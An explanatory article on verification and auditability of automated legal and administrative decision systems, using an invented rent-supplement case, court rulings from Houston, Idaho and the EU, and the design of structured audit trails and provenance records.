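# Deterministic verification and auditability in AI systems that make legal and regulatory decisions

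## Automated decisions and the legal duties behind them

Government agencies make very large numbers of legal decisions, such as who gets a housing benefit, how much tax a trader owes and whether a clinic keeps its licence. They now use software for much of this work. An *automated decision system* is software that makes, or materially helps to make, a decision about a person or organisation under legal rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for agencies from Australia's federal complaints body, covers programs that decide a case outright and programs that recommend an outcome to an official. It also covers programs that only display the relevant legislation, summarise a file or pull in facts from another database. These supporting uses belong in the definition because a wrong fact from a database can determine the outcome before an official considers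 the case.

When a program misapplies a rule, it can get every case of that type wrong until somebody notices, while a clerk who misreads the same rule affects only the cases they handle. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud in 2015, and many of them lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered. Such errors explain the interest in auditability, the degree to which a competent outsider can establish how a decision was made and whether it followed the rules.

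### The path of a legal decision

An official who decides a case properly establishes the facts, finds the rule that governs them, applies it, states reasons, and leaves the result open to review by somebody else. An invented benefit makes these stages concrete. Suppose a city pays a rent supplement under three clauses:

1. A resident with a weekly income of at most 400 qualifies for the supplement.
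2. A full-time student does not qualify.
3. Clause 2 does not apply to a student with a dependent child.

Ana lives in the city, has a weekly income of 380, studies full time and has a child. Her income satisfies clause 1. Clause 2 would exclude her as a student, but clause 3 exempts student parents from clause 2, so she qualifies.

Suppose a program contains clauses 1 and 2 but lacks clause 3. It compares 380 with 400, then applies the exclusion of full-time students and refuses Ana without taking her child into account. The refusal letter looks sound because it cites that exclusion, which is a real clause of the law. Ana will get the same refusal if she applies again, and so will every other student parent in the city. Everyone else gets the right answer, so the agency could run the program for a long time without suspecting an error.

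Ana can also lose at the first stage, before the program applies any clause. If the application form doesn't ask about children, a program with all three clauses will still refuse her. The Ombudsman's guide warns that narrow questions and badly worded fields lead to decisions based on too little information, without anyone realising that more was needed. In practice, establishing the facts is often the slowest part. Afane and colleagues attribute the collapse of American unemployment offices during the pandemic mainly to fact-finding. Staff had to work out why each claimant had left a job and whether the employer's papers supported the employer's account.

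The rent supplement is simpler than most law in that all its conditions have yes-or-no answers. Many statutes instead require an official to weigh the circumstances, for example to decide whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or whether to grant something that the official "may" grant. Lawyers call this *discretion*, and it makes applying the rule to the facts harder to automate.

### Hand-written rules, statistical scores and language models

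Different kinds of software enter a legal decision at different points and go wrong in different ways. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes by what each allows officials, auditors and citizens to do. Three broader groups are enough to follow a legal decision: hand-written rules, statistical models that score cases, and language models, including the agents built on them.

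Automated systems mostly apply the law through hand-written rules. Programmers turn the legal conditions into code, which checks each case against them. Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN work this way to determine eligibility for public benefits. Rystrøm and colleagues note that failures in these systems typically came from wrongly coded rules. Ana's missing clause is a small example. Even when each rule is readable, thousands of interacting rules can be too much for any one person to follow. Afane and colleagues credit the legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s with stopping and deferring the decision when a required fact was missing. Those systems never spread far, because experts had to translate statutes by hand, provision by provision, and the result broke when the law changed.

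Developers build a statistical scoring system by fitting a model to past cases, and the model turns a new case into a number without applying any legal clause. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability, so an auditor can read the weights. With more complex models, the auditor can only enter cases and observe the results. Officials usually use scores early in the decision process, as a reason to investigate someone or as one piece of evidence. In Ana's city, a score might select her for an income check, but it could not establish whether clause 3 covers her.

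Language models can be used at every stage of a decision, from reading letters and extracting facts to looking up provisions, proposing an outcome and drafting the reasons. Governments are exploring them for communication with the public, drafting and internal administration, according to *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a study of models for Dutch government use. Their fluent output can still be legally wrong. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to guide business owners through local regulation, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues trace this error to a lack of testing on local law. A member of Congress said some employees at the US Department of Veterans Affairs report that claims-processing tools produce incorrect information, according to Robles (2026) in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. That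 complaint is second-hand and gives no error rate.

Afane and colleagues measured one error at the fact-finding stage, which is deciding a claim when necessary facts are missing. With Colorado's labour department, which had piloted AI tools for its adjudicators, they wrote 250 questions on the state's unemployment law. In 56% of the questions, they withheld facts that the decision depended on, so the right answer was "inconclusive". They gave four AI products the same statutes and official guidance. The products were right 84% to 90% of the time on complete cases, but averaged 15% on incomplete ones, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8% and GPT 5.2 at 30%. Sonnet wrongly denied the claim in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

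The prompt in that first test asked for a "clear determination", which may have pushed the models towards deciding. The researchers then told the models not to decide when information was missing. GPT 5.2's score rose to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones, because it now left undecided some claims that it had enough information to decide. Changing the procedure worked better. One step listed the legal requirements, another checked each requirement against the stated facts, and a supervisory step reviewed both before the system gave an answer. With Sonnet 4.5, this procedure scored 89% on both kinds of case.

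Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to current error rates. The test cases were also tidier than real files, where accounts conflict and facts are ambiguous rather than absent. Still, the experiment isolates a fault that a correct set of clauses cannot fix. A system invents a fact if it refuses Ana when her file contains no information about children.

### Authority, notice, reasons and review

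A private company can often tolerate a known error rate, but a public agency is bound by public law, which controls how the state uses its powers, and a wrong refusal can be unlawful. *Opening Remarks* (Gordon, 2026), a speech by a judge of Australia's High Court to a conference of administrative lawyers, gives a checklist for any use of AI: lawful authority, procedural fairness, transparency and explainability, intelligible reasons, and reviewability. Gordon would first ask what task the statute gave the decision-maker.

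Authority comes first because an agency has only the powers that legislation gives it. No clause of the rent-supplement law lets the city refuse a low-income student with a child, so a program that refuses Ana has no legal basis, however carefully built. Under the Ombudsman's guide, agencies should find authority both for the decision and for automating it, and the authorisation should name a post whose holder bears ultimate responsibility.

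Discretionary decisions are difficult to automate lawfully. If a statute calls for judgement and a program applies a fixed rule instead, the agency may have failed to exercise the power at all, a defect lawyers call *fettering*. Australia's Administrative Review Council concluded in 2004 that systems which make decisions themselves are generally suitable only for the non-discretionary parts. The courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and the Ombudsman tells agencies to take independent legal advice before automating one. A bill that the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026 would prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a site that tracks Australian parliamentary business (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

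Notice means telling people what the agency proposes to do, and why, while they can still respond. This might help Ana more than any later appeal. If the city told her that it intended to refuse her because she is a full-time student, she could reply that she has a child. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, a United Kingdom data-protection law, has given people rights over significant decisions that use personal data and rest solely on automated processing. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these rights do not apply where a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

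Huq argues that an older duty can fill the gap. It requires public authorities to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision, and it comes from the *Tameside* case. An education minister had ordered a council to go ahead with a school reorganisation because he doubted that it could select pupils for its grammar schools in time. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock held that the minister had not adequately informed himself, since he had never established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers. Huq would extend the inquiry to whether the AI system is suitable for the task and how reliable it is.

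This is an argument about what the law should be. The existing test is lenient, since a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more a rational decision depends on the system's reliability.

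Much depends on the human in the loop, who may not have enough time. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

Reasons connect the decision to the law. The Ombudsman's guide expects a statement of reasons to set out:

- the decision itself;
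- the findings on the important facts, with an assessment of the evidence;
- why the agency preferred this outcome to the alternatives;
- the power and the legal test behind it;
- the ways to challenge it.

Ana needs the reasons for the decision as well as the outcome. A notice that reads "Refused under clause 2 as a full-time student; no finding about dependent children" shows her what to challenge, whereas "Not eligible" does not. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), a study of explanations in California's CalFresh food-benefit programme, likewise argues that automated explanations should state the legal basis, so that the person affected and any reviewer can test it against the statute.

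Language models make the duty to give reasons look easier to meet than it is, because they write fluent reasons on request. Rystrøm and colleagues caution that such text does not necessarily reflect the basis of the output. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, an article on their use in administrative decisions, accepts that model-written reasons can meet the legal duty in some circumstances, but stresses that officials need systems they can effectively oversee.

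Review lets someone who didn't make the original decision correct it. A tribunal can usually decide the case afresh on its merits, while a court on judicial review considers whether the decision was lawful. Both depend on people complaining, and Ana may well believe her letter and not complain. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports record backlogs in the UK tribunals that hear administrative appeals. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) observes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. An agency that relies on appeals to expose its coding errors will probably wait a long time, while those errors affect more decisions.

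### Verification and validation

*Verification* is checking whether software follows its *specification*, a written statement of what the program must do. *Validation* is checking whether the specification itself is right, which for software that makes legal decisions means whether it matches the law.

Ana's refusal could have come about in two ways. In the first, an analyst wrote down all three clauses and a programmer left out the last one. Verification catches this error if the tester picks the right case. For a student parent with an income of 380, the specification requires a grant, but the program refuses it. Among residents, the three conditions (income within the limit, full-time study, dependent child) can combine in eight ways, and the faulty program gives the wrong answer only for Ana's combination.

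Or perhaps the analyst worked from a policy manual that predates clause 3 and wrote down only two clauses, which the programmer coded correctly. Verification then finds no error, and even a test with Ana's exact details passes, because the specification also calls for a refusal. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the specification with the statute.

The Ombudsman's guide recommends checking both that the code implements the rules and that the rules match the law, though it calls both checks verification. It states that publishing the rules does not show whether the code implements them correctly, and recommends involving the agency's policy staff in test cases. To keep the rules consistent with the law, it advises agencies to follow the structure of the legislation closely, label each rule with the section it came from, and check any rule drawn from a policy document against the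 Act. An analyst who did this for the rent supplement would find that the specification has no rule corresponding to clause 3 of the statute.

Validating a coded rule can require checking it against laws other than the statute it implements. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that denies benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. An agency might code the rule exactly as its benefit policy states it, and the rule might still discriminate against women on maternity leave. Comparing the code with the policy line by line would not reveal the problem. To find it, a reviewer would have to know discrimination law and something about who applies for the benefit.

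## Auditability, and how it differs from transparency and explanation

To compare a coded rule with the law, a reviewer needs the rule as the system applied it, the facts of the case, and permission to examine both. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be systematically and independently evaluated for compliance with predefined standards. The paper includes the processes for developing, testing, deploying and maintaining the system in that evaluation, so an agency with excellent software can still fail an audit because of poor record-keeping.

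The word "independently" rules out a system that only its own developer can assess. Predefined standards are just as important. If the rent-supplement law provided only that the city may help deserving residents, a perfect record of Ana's case would show what happened to her, but an auditor would have nothing to compare it with. Verma and colleagues add that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, although both qualities help.

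The standard for auditing a legal decision is the law, and a decision can be more or less auditable. For example, an outsider might be able to confirm the income figure in Ana's file but have no way to find out which version of the program refused her.

### Reviewability

Verma and colleagues build on an earlier idea, *reviewability*. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes this idea from English administrative law. English judges have long reviewed decisions by officials whose minds they cannot inspect. They mostly ask whether the official followed a lawful process, rather than whether the outcome was the best one. Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewing automated decisions the same way, which requires records of the whole process, including the human parts.

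They divide the process into four stages:

- commissioning, which covers defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying the system;
- model building, from collecting data to testing;
- decision-making, which includes deployment, daily use and the consequences of each decision;
- investigation, meaning audits and disclosure to outsiders.

The problem that led to the refusal of Ana's application could have started at any of the first three stages. The city might have commissioned an application form with no question about children, the developers might have tested the program without any student parents among the test cases, or a clerk might have mistyped her income. Cobbe and colleagues insist that the records must show what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual.

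The proposal is a framework for choosing which information to record. That information should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will review it. The framework does not recommend recording everything, because a mass of logs costs a lot to store, exposes private information and can make the one entry that matters hard to find. It does not specify which records a particular system needs.

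AI systems can be opaque for several reasons. Companies conceal some details for commercial reasons. Other details are public but make sense only to people with technical training, and some models work in ways that even experts struggle to follow. Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people responsible never think to write something down. Research on explaining models mostly addresses the technical kinds of opacity, and it cannot recover reasons that nobody recorded, such as why a question was left off a form five years ago.

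### One decision or the whole system

An auditor can examine Ana's refusal or the program that produced it. To examine the refusal, the auditor needs the facts the program used, the rules in force that day and the name of anyone who approved the result. To examine the program, the auditor might run it on all eight combinations of the three conditions, or look at every student the city refused in a year.

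Each audit can miss what the other finds. Running the eight combinations would expose the missing clause before Ana applied, but it would not reveal that a clerk had typed 480 instead of 380. Checking her file would catch the typing error and could show that the city wrongly refused her, but it would not show how many other student parents the city had refused.

The evidence needed also depends on who is asking for it. An internal reviewer needs the most evidence: source code, test results, error reports and rejected designs. The reviewer also needs enough authority to get faults repaired. But outsiders have little reason to trust an internal reviewer's findings. Verma and colleagues report that the public does not see internal audits as independent, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely release the results.

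An outside auditor needs much of the same material and a legal right to obtain it. If a private company supplied the software, that right usually has to be in the contract. Cobbe and colleagues advise buyers to make sure they can audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. If the audit comes after deployment, the system may do harm for a long time before anyone fixes it.

A court asks narrower questions, such as whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that judges can often answer these without understanding a model's workings, by looking at the factors its designers chose, the training data, the data entered for the case and any output an official relied on. Getting this evidence into court is harder. In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) consider British courts poorly equipped to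 scrutinise government systems, of which they count at least 55. They propose building algorithmic audits into the *duty of candour*, a public authority's obligation to be open with the court about the decision under challenge.

Ana needs far less material, just prompt notice and reasons in words she can follow. Cobbe and colleagues see little reason why members of the public like her should have to evaluate systems they usually cannot refuse.

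### Transparency, explainability, interpretability and accuracy

*Transparency* means that information about a system is available. Suppose Ana's city publishes its program's source code, and anyone can see that the current version contains clause 3. The city updates the program every few weeks but does not record which version handled which application. Neither Ana nor an auditor can use the published code to find out why she lost in March, because it may not be the version used in her case. A system can also be auditable without being public. A tax authority might hide its fraud checks from taxpayers, who could otherwise work around them, but still give an independent auditor every rule and every case.

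*Explainability* concerns whether people can understand how a system works or why it produced a result. Suppose the city uses a neural network to fill in application files from scanned letters, and stores each letter beside the values the network extracted. If the network read "my daughter, aged four" as no dependent children, nobody could say why. An auditor could still see the error by comparing the letter with the logged values, and could count similar errors across a thousand letters.

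That method works because a person can read the letter and know the right answer. A fraud-risk score has no such answer for a single case. With complete logs, an auditor could check the inputs and compare error rates between groups of people, but could not establish from them that Ana deserved a 7. Opacity therefore still makes auditing harder, and Verma and colleagues count the lack of explainability among the main technical obstacles.

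A separate tool can produce an explanation after a decision is made. *Interpretability* is a property of the model itself, and means that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. The logistic regression behind Pennsylvania's child-welfare scores has this property. Even so, if a county using such a model overwrote a family's data whenever a new report arrived, nobody could recompute last year's score.

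*Accuracy* is how often a system gets the right answer. A program might decide 99% of cases correctly and keep no records that would let anyone find the other 1%. The program that lacks clause 3 could keep flawless records and still refuse Ana every time, though the records would help someone discover the error.

### Houston: scores that teachers could not recalculate

Courts seldom use the word auditability, but several have had to decide how much of a decision a person must be able to check. From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. The district aimed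 to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In 2014 a teachers' union and several of its members sued.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes a system that almost nobody outside SAS could audit. SAS withheld its code from the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it never verified the scores and that any teacher who tried to replicate one would fail. The teachers' expert could not replicate one either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

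The scores also depended on one another, and in such a system auditing one decision requires auditing the whole system. When teachers asked why it would not recalculate a faulty score, the district replied that it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might change other teachers' results. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them.

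Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples had since been destroyed and could not be retested, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals. A description of the laboratory's general methods had not been enough in that case. Smith held that a general description of EVAAS was not enough for the teachers either, because due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required that they have a chance to test the accuracy of their own scores.

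He used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated the score correctly, by its own method and from the right data. He considered separately whether the score measured good teaching, and the teachers lost on that point. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" if they are rationally related to a legitimate aim. Under this ruling, a school district could use a poor measure of teaching if teachers were able to check the calculation.

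Smith held that the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", so he did not order SAS to reveal anything. The district could use secret software, but it could not dismiss teachers based on scores they had no fair chance to verify. The case did not require him to consider a technical compromise, such as a cryptographic proof that a secret program had followed its rules.

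The ruling has limited force as precedent, because Smith only refused to decide the claim in the district's favour without a trial, and no trial followed. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported a settlement in which the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

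### Idaho: a simple formula with inputs nobody could contest

Idaho's Medicaid programme, a form of American public health cover, sets a yearly care budget for adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. An assessor interviews the person and a relative or guardian, then records the person's needs on a form. Software converts those needs into a dollar amount by addition and subtraction. For one participant, K.C., the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then adjusted for her other needs.

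After the state cut budgets in 2011, a group of participants sued in the case now known as *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil-liberties group that represents the participants. The litigation forced the state to reveal the calculation, but the letters telling people about their budgets were still inadequate. Judge Lynn Winmill objected, in a ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), that the notice listed factors that might have affected a budget without identifying which ones had affected each person's.

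Once the participants' lawyers could examine the tool and the data behind it, they could audit the whole system. Winmill set out the results in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The state had begun with 3,512 participant records, but its software could use only 733 of them to build the tool. One of the unusable records had a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little money, but they had never checked how many people had actually received too little. While the state still let a human reconsider the tool's figure, 62% of the budgets increased after reconsideration.

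Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that this alone violated due process. He went further than Smith later did in Houston, where the surviving claim concerned only the teachers' inability to check their scores.

Participants also needed to check the assessments used in the formula. Assessors scored part of each interview in a copyrighted booklet, the SIB-R, which covers abilities such as copying a circle and behaviour such as destroying property. They then copied the points by hand onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the relevant questions and answers, but could not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. So even if K.C. could follow every addition in her budget, she might have no way to prove that the assessor had scored her wrongly.

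Appeals also lacked the predefined standards mentioned in the definition. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the agency had defined that phrase. The manager used her own judgement, and the state did not tell people why it had turned them down. Nobody could audit a refusal, because there was no written rule to compare it with.

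Winmill gave the state 90 days to produce plans to address these faults. The state had to define "health and safety", improve the tool and test it regularly, and let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet in appeals. It also had to secure a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and one service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

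The publisher of the booklet feared that it would lose sales and that people would rehearse their answers. Winmill thought that a protective order, which restricts what people may do with a document, and disclosure of only the necessary pages would largely address these concerns. The court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave everyone, including people outside the programme, the right to inspect and copy the state's budget formulas, software and supporting data, but it left out the SIB-R.

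Seven years later the parties were disputing the manual for a replacement assessment. The publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing it, although the US District Court for the District of Idaho noted that anyone could buy it from the publisher's website. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that participants must be able to obtain the information, subject to conditions, when they appeal a cut. Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, summed up the state's choice as sharing the information or finding another vendor.

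Access to the formula has not been enough to produce a sound system. The ACLU of Idaho, in its own account of *K.W. v. Armstrong*, says that Idaho has yet to introduce a fair replacement and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

### Austria: the right to an explanation

The European case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later sent her information showing that her credit standing was very good, and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". CK therefore had an explanation, but it did not fit the decision, and she could not find out how Dun & Bradstreet had actually scored her.

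A court-appointed expert in Vienna drew up a list of what she would need:

- the personal data the company had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let her verify all this, the expert added a list of scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This comes close to what the Houston teachers wanted.

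The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision based solely on automated processing. Scholars disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If its real assessment differed from the one it had described to that person, it must explain the difference.

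The judges suggested that, to meet this duty, a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail is not enough. A complete audit trail would therefore be a poor explanation for Ana, even though an auditor would want one.

The suggested explanation can also fail to reveal an error in the program. If the city's program lacks clause 3, the city can truthfully tell Ana that she would have qualified had she not been a full-time student. She could understand this accurate account of the program at once, but it would not tell her that the law exempts student parents.

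The judges ruled that a company claiming trade secrets cannot decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An official body can therefore check material that the person never sees. How well this protects the person probably depends on whether the authority has staff who can understand the system.

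Like the rights in the UK GDPR, the EU right to an explanation does not apply once a human plays a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, narrows this gap. It covers an organisation's decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

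Article 86 might not help Ana, though, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written entirely by people, and her city's program probably does only that. The GDPR has no such limit, so she would have to rely on it if the program refused her without any human involvement.

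## Structured audit trails

Explanations, court disclosure and outside audits all depend on what the agency recorded when it made the decision. An *audit trail* is the structured record of a decision's inputs, rules, steps, authority and outcome. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for a record that also covers how an organisation chose, tested and released the system. This record is *tamper-evident*, meaning that an auditor can detect later alterations. Ana's city needs a record of her claim and of how the program that refused her came into use.

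### The record of one decision

Suppose the city's program still lacks clause 3. A language model reads the documents that applicants send in and passes the facts to the program, which applies the rules. The program refuses Ana on 9 March 2026, she complains, and a review officer reverses the refusal in April. A complete record of her claim could look like this:

| Field | Entry for Ana's claim | What an auditor can learn |
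|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Rent-supplement law, clauses 1 and 2. The Head of Housing Benefits authorised automated decisions on 12 January 2026. | Whether the city had the power to make this decision, and to make it by program |
| Input facts and sources | Weekly income: 380 (payslip). Full-time student: yes (college letter). Dependent child: yes (Ana's covering letter). | What the city took to be true, and where each fact came from |
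| Versions | Rules: version 14, in use since 2 February. Document-reading model: release of 15 January. | Which rules and software produced the result |
| Decision points | Income of 380 is within the limit of 400: passed. Full-time student: excluded under clause 2. | How the program got from the facts to the outcome |
| Outcome | Refused on 9 March at 10:42. The city posted the notice the same day. | What the city decided, and when it told her |
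| Human interventions | On 6 March a clerk compared the income with the payslip and corrected it from 480 to 380. Nobody reviewed the refusal before the city sent it. | Who changed or approved anything |
| Later changes | On 2 April a review officer reversed the refusal under clause 3 and awarded the supplement from 9 March. On 20 April version 15 of the rules added clause 3. | Whether the decision still stands, and whether the city fixed the cause |

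Ana's file shows she has a dependent child, yet neither decision point uses that fact. An auditor who knows clause 3 could spot the fault from this record alone. This is why audit trails should store each decision point as well as the final answer. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, likewise keeps the result of every condition the system tested.

The record should distinguish "no" from "not asked". If the application form had no question about children and the program stored the blank as "no", an auditor would see a childless student whom the city had correctly refused. The record should also keep old values when somebody corrects them. If the review officer had overwritten "refused" with "granted", nobody could tell that Ana had gone 24 days without the money.

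An auditor may want proof that a fact came from the stated source. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that each source sign its own fact with a cryptographic key. Ana's college would sign a statement that she studies full time, including her claim number and an expiry date, so nobody could alter the statement or reuse it for another claim. The signature would prove that the college made the statement, but not that the college's enrolment list was correct.

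A record also needs to identify the exact version of the rules, since "the rent rules" could mean any of fifteen versions. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for records of AI decisions, acknowledges that its records can name a policy without preserving the version that applied. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) closes this gap by storing a digital fingerprint of the policy file in each record and running the decision from that same file. The model version needs to be tracked too. In *Documentation*, the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, advised organisations to track every model update so that they can explain a decision by reference to the version that made it.

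Logs often merge a decision with its consequences. Abak records the decision, the instruction to carry it out, the action and the observed effect as four separate events. After the review officer awards Ana the supplement, the city still has to instruct its payment system, the payment system has to send the money, and the money has to reach her account. A record that ends with "granted" doesn't show whether any of this happened. With separate entries, an auditor can also compare the amount the officer authorised with the amount the payment system sent.

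Some of the answers are outside Ana's file. Somebody approved version 14 of the rules, perhaps after waiving a test for student parents because a deadline was close. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and waivers in the same trail as technical events such as a new release, along with the responsible person, the reasons and any conditions. Every entry has fields for the time, the system, the person or program that acted and the model involved, so an auditor can put the approval, the release and the refusals that followed on one timeline.

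### Server logs and later summaries

A web server already keeps a log, and its entry for Ana's refusal might be:

`2026-03-09 10:42:07 POST /claims/0417/decide 200 184ms`

Engineers use these logs to find crashes and slow pages. This line shows that the program processed claim 0417 in 184 milliseconds without a technical fault (200 is the web's standard code for success). It doesn't include Ana's income, the rules or the reason for the refusal.

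A caseworker might instead write a summary after Ana complains: "Applicant is a full-time student and does not meet the criteria. Decision checked." This is easier to read but less reliable than it looks. The caseworker already knew which outcome the city would have to defend, and may have checked the rules in force that week instead of version 14.

Summaries are also hard to search. To find everyone the missing clause harmed, somebody would have to read every file, and would still miss any applicant whose caseworker hadn't mentioned the children. With structured records, one query can find them all by listing every refusal under version 14 where the income is at most 400 and the applicant is both a student and a parent.

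Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which model version was running, which instructions and settings it had, and who approved its release. In many organisations this information is scattered across test-tracking software, configuration files and email threads. A good audit trail would spare the reviewers that search, though they would still have to work out why the customer got bad advice.

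### What a language model adds to the record

For a program made of hand-written rules, the facts and the exact version are most of what an auditor needs. A language model's output also depends on everything in its input and on the settings for that particular call. The record therefore needs:

- the full prompt, including the developer's standing instructions as well as the text of the case;
- any documents that a search step retrieved and added to the prompt;
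- the exact model version;
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word;
- every tool call, meaning a request from the model to another program, along with the reply.

The retrieved documents are easy to leave out of an audit trail. Suppose the city lets a model propose outcomes, and the model wrongly recommends refusing a student parent. The search step may have retrieved an old manual without clause 3, in which case the city needs to fix its document collection, or it may have retrieved the current law and the model misapplied it. Both faults produce the same recommendation, so an auditor has to see the retrieved text to tell them apart.

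OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging calls to language models, covers most of this list. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, since a request for "gpt-4" might go to a dated release such as "gpt-4-0613". Other fields hold the temperature and the seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely, but not certain, to give the same result.

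But prompts, outputs and standing instructions often contain personal data, so under this standard software does not record them unless someone turns that on. An agency that installed a logging tool with the default settings could see how much text the model had processed about Ana, but not read any of it.

### Provenance graphs

A table like Ana's becomes awkward when one document feeds several decisions or a fact passes through several hands. A *provenance graph* stores the history as a network of linked items. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, set out a vocabulary for such graphs that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, adopted. An *entity* is a thing, such as a payslip or a decision. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. Named relations connect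 them, and Ana's refusal would include these:

- The refusal `wasGeneratedBy` the program's run on 9 March.
- The run `used` the income figure and the student status.
- The income figure `wasDerivedFrom` the payslip.
- The run `wasAssociatedWith` the program, with version 14 of the rules as its *plan*, the PROV term for the steps an agent intends to follow.
- The program `actedOnBehalfOf` the Head of Housing Benefits, who keeps some responsibility for the result.

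An auditor can follow these links back from the refusal to the payslip. If the language model misread a batch of payslips, the city can also follow the links forwards to every decision that used the wrong figures. Version 15, which adds clause 3, enters the graph as a *revision* of version 14.

PROV distinguishes between using something and deriving a result from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the program might load Ana's whole file, including the record of her child, and refuse her without testing whether she has a child. A graph of everything the program loaded would wrongly suggest that it had taken the child into account. PROV does not define when one thing derives from another, so the city's developers would have to record which facts each rule tested.

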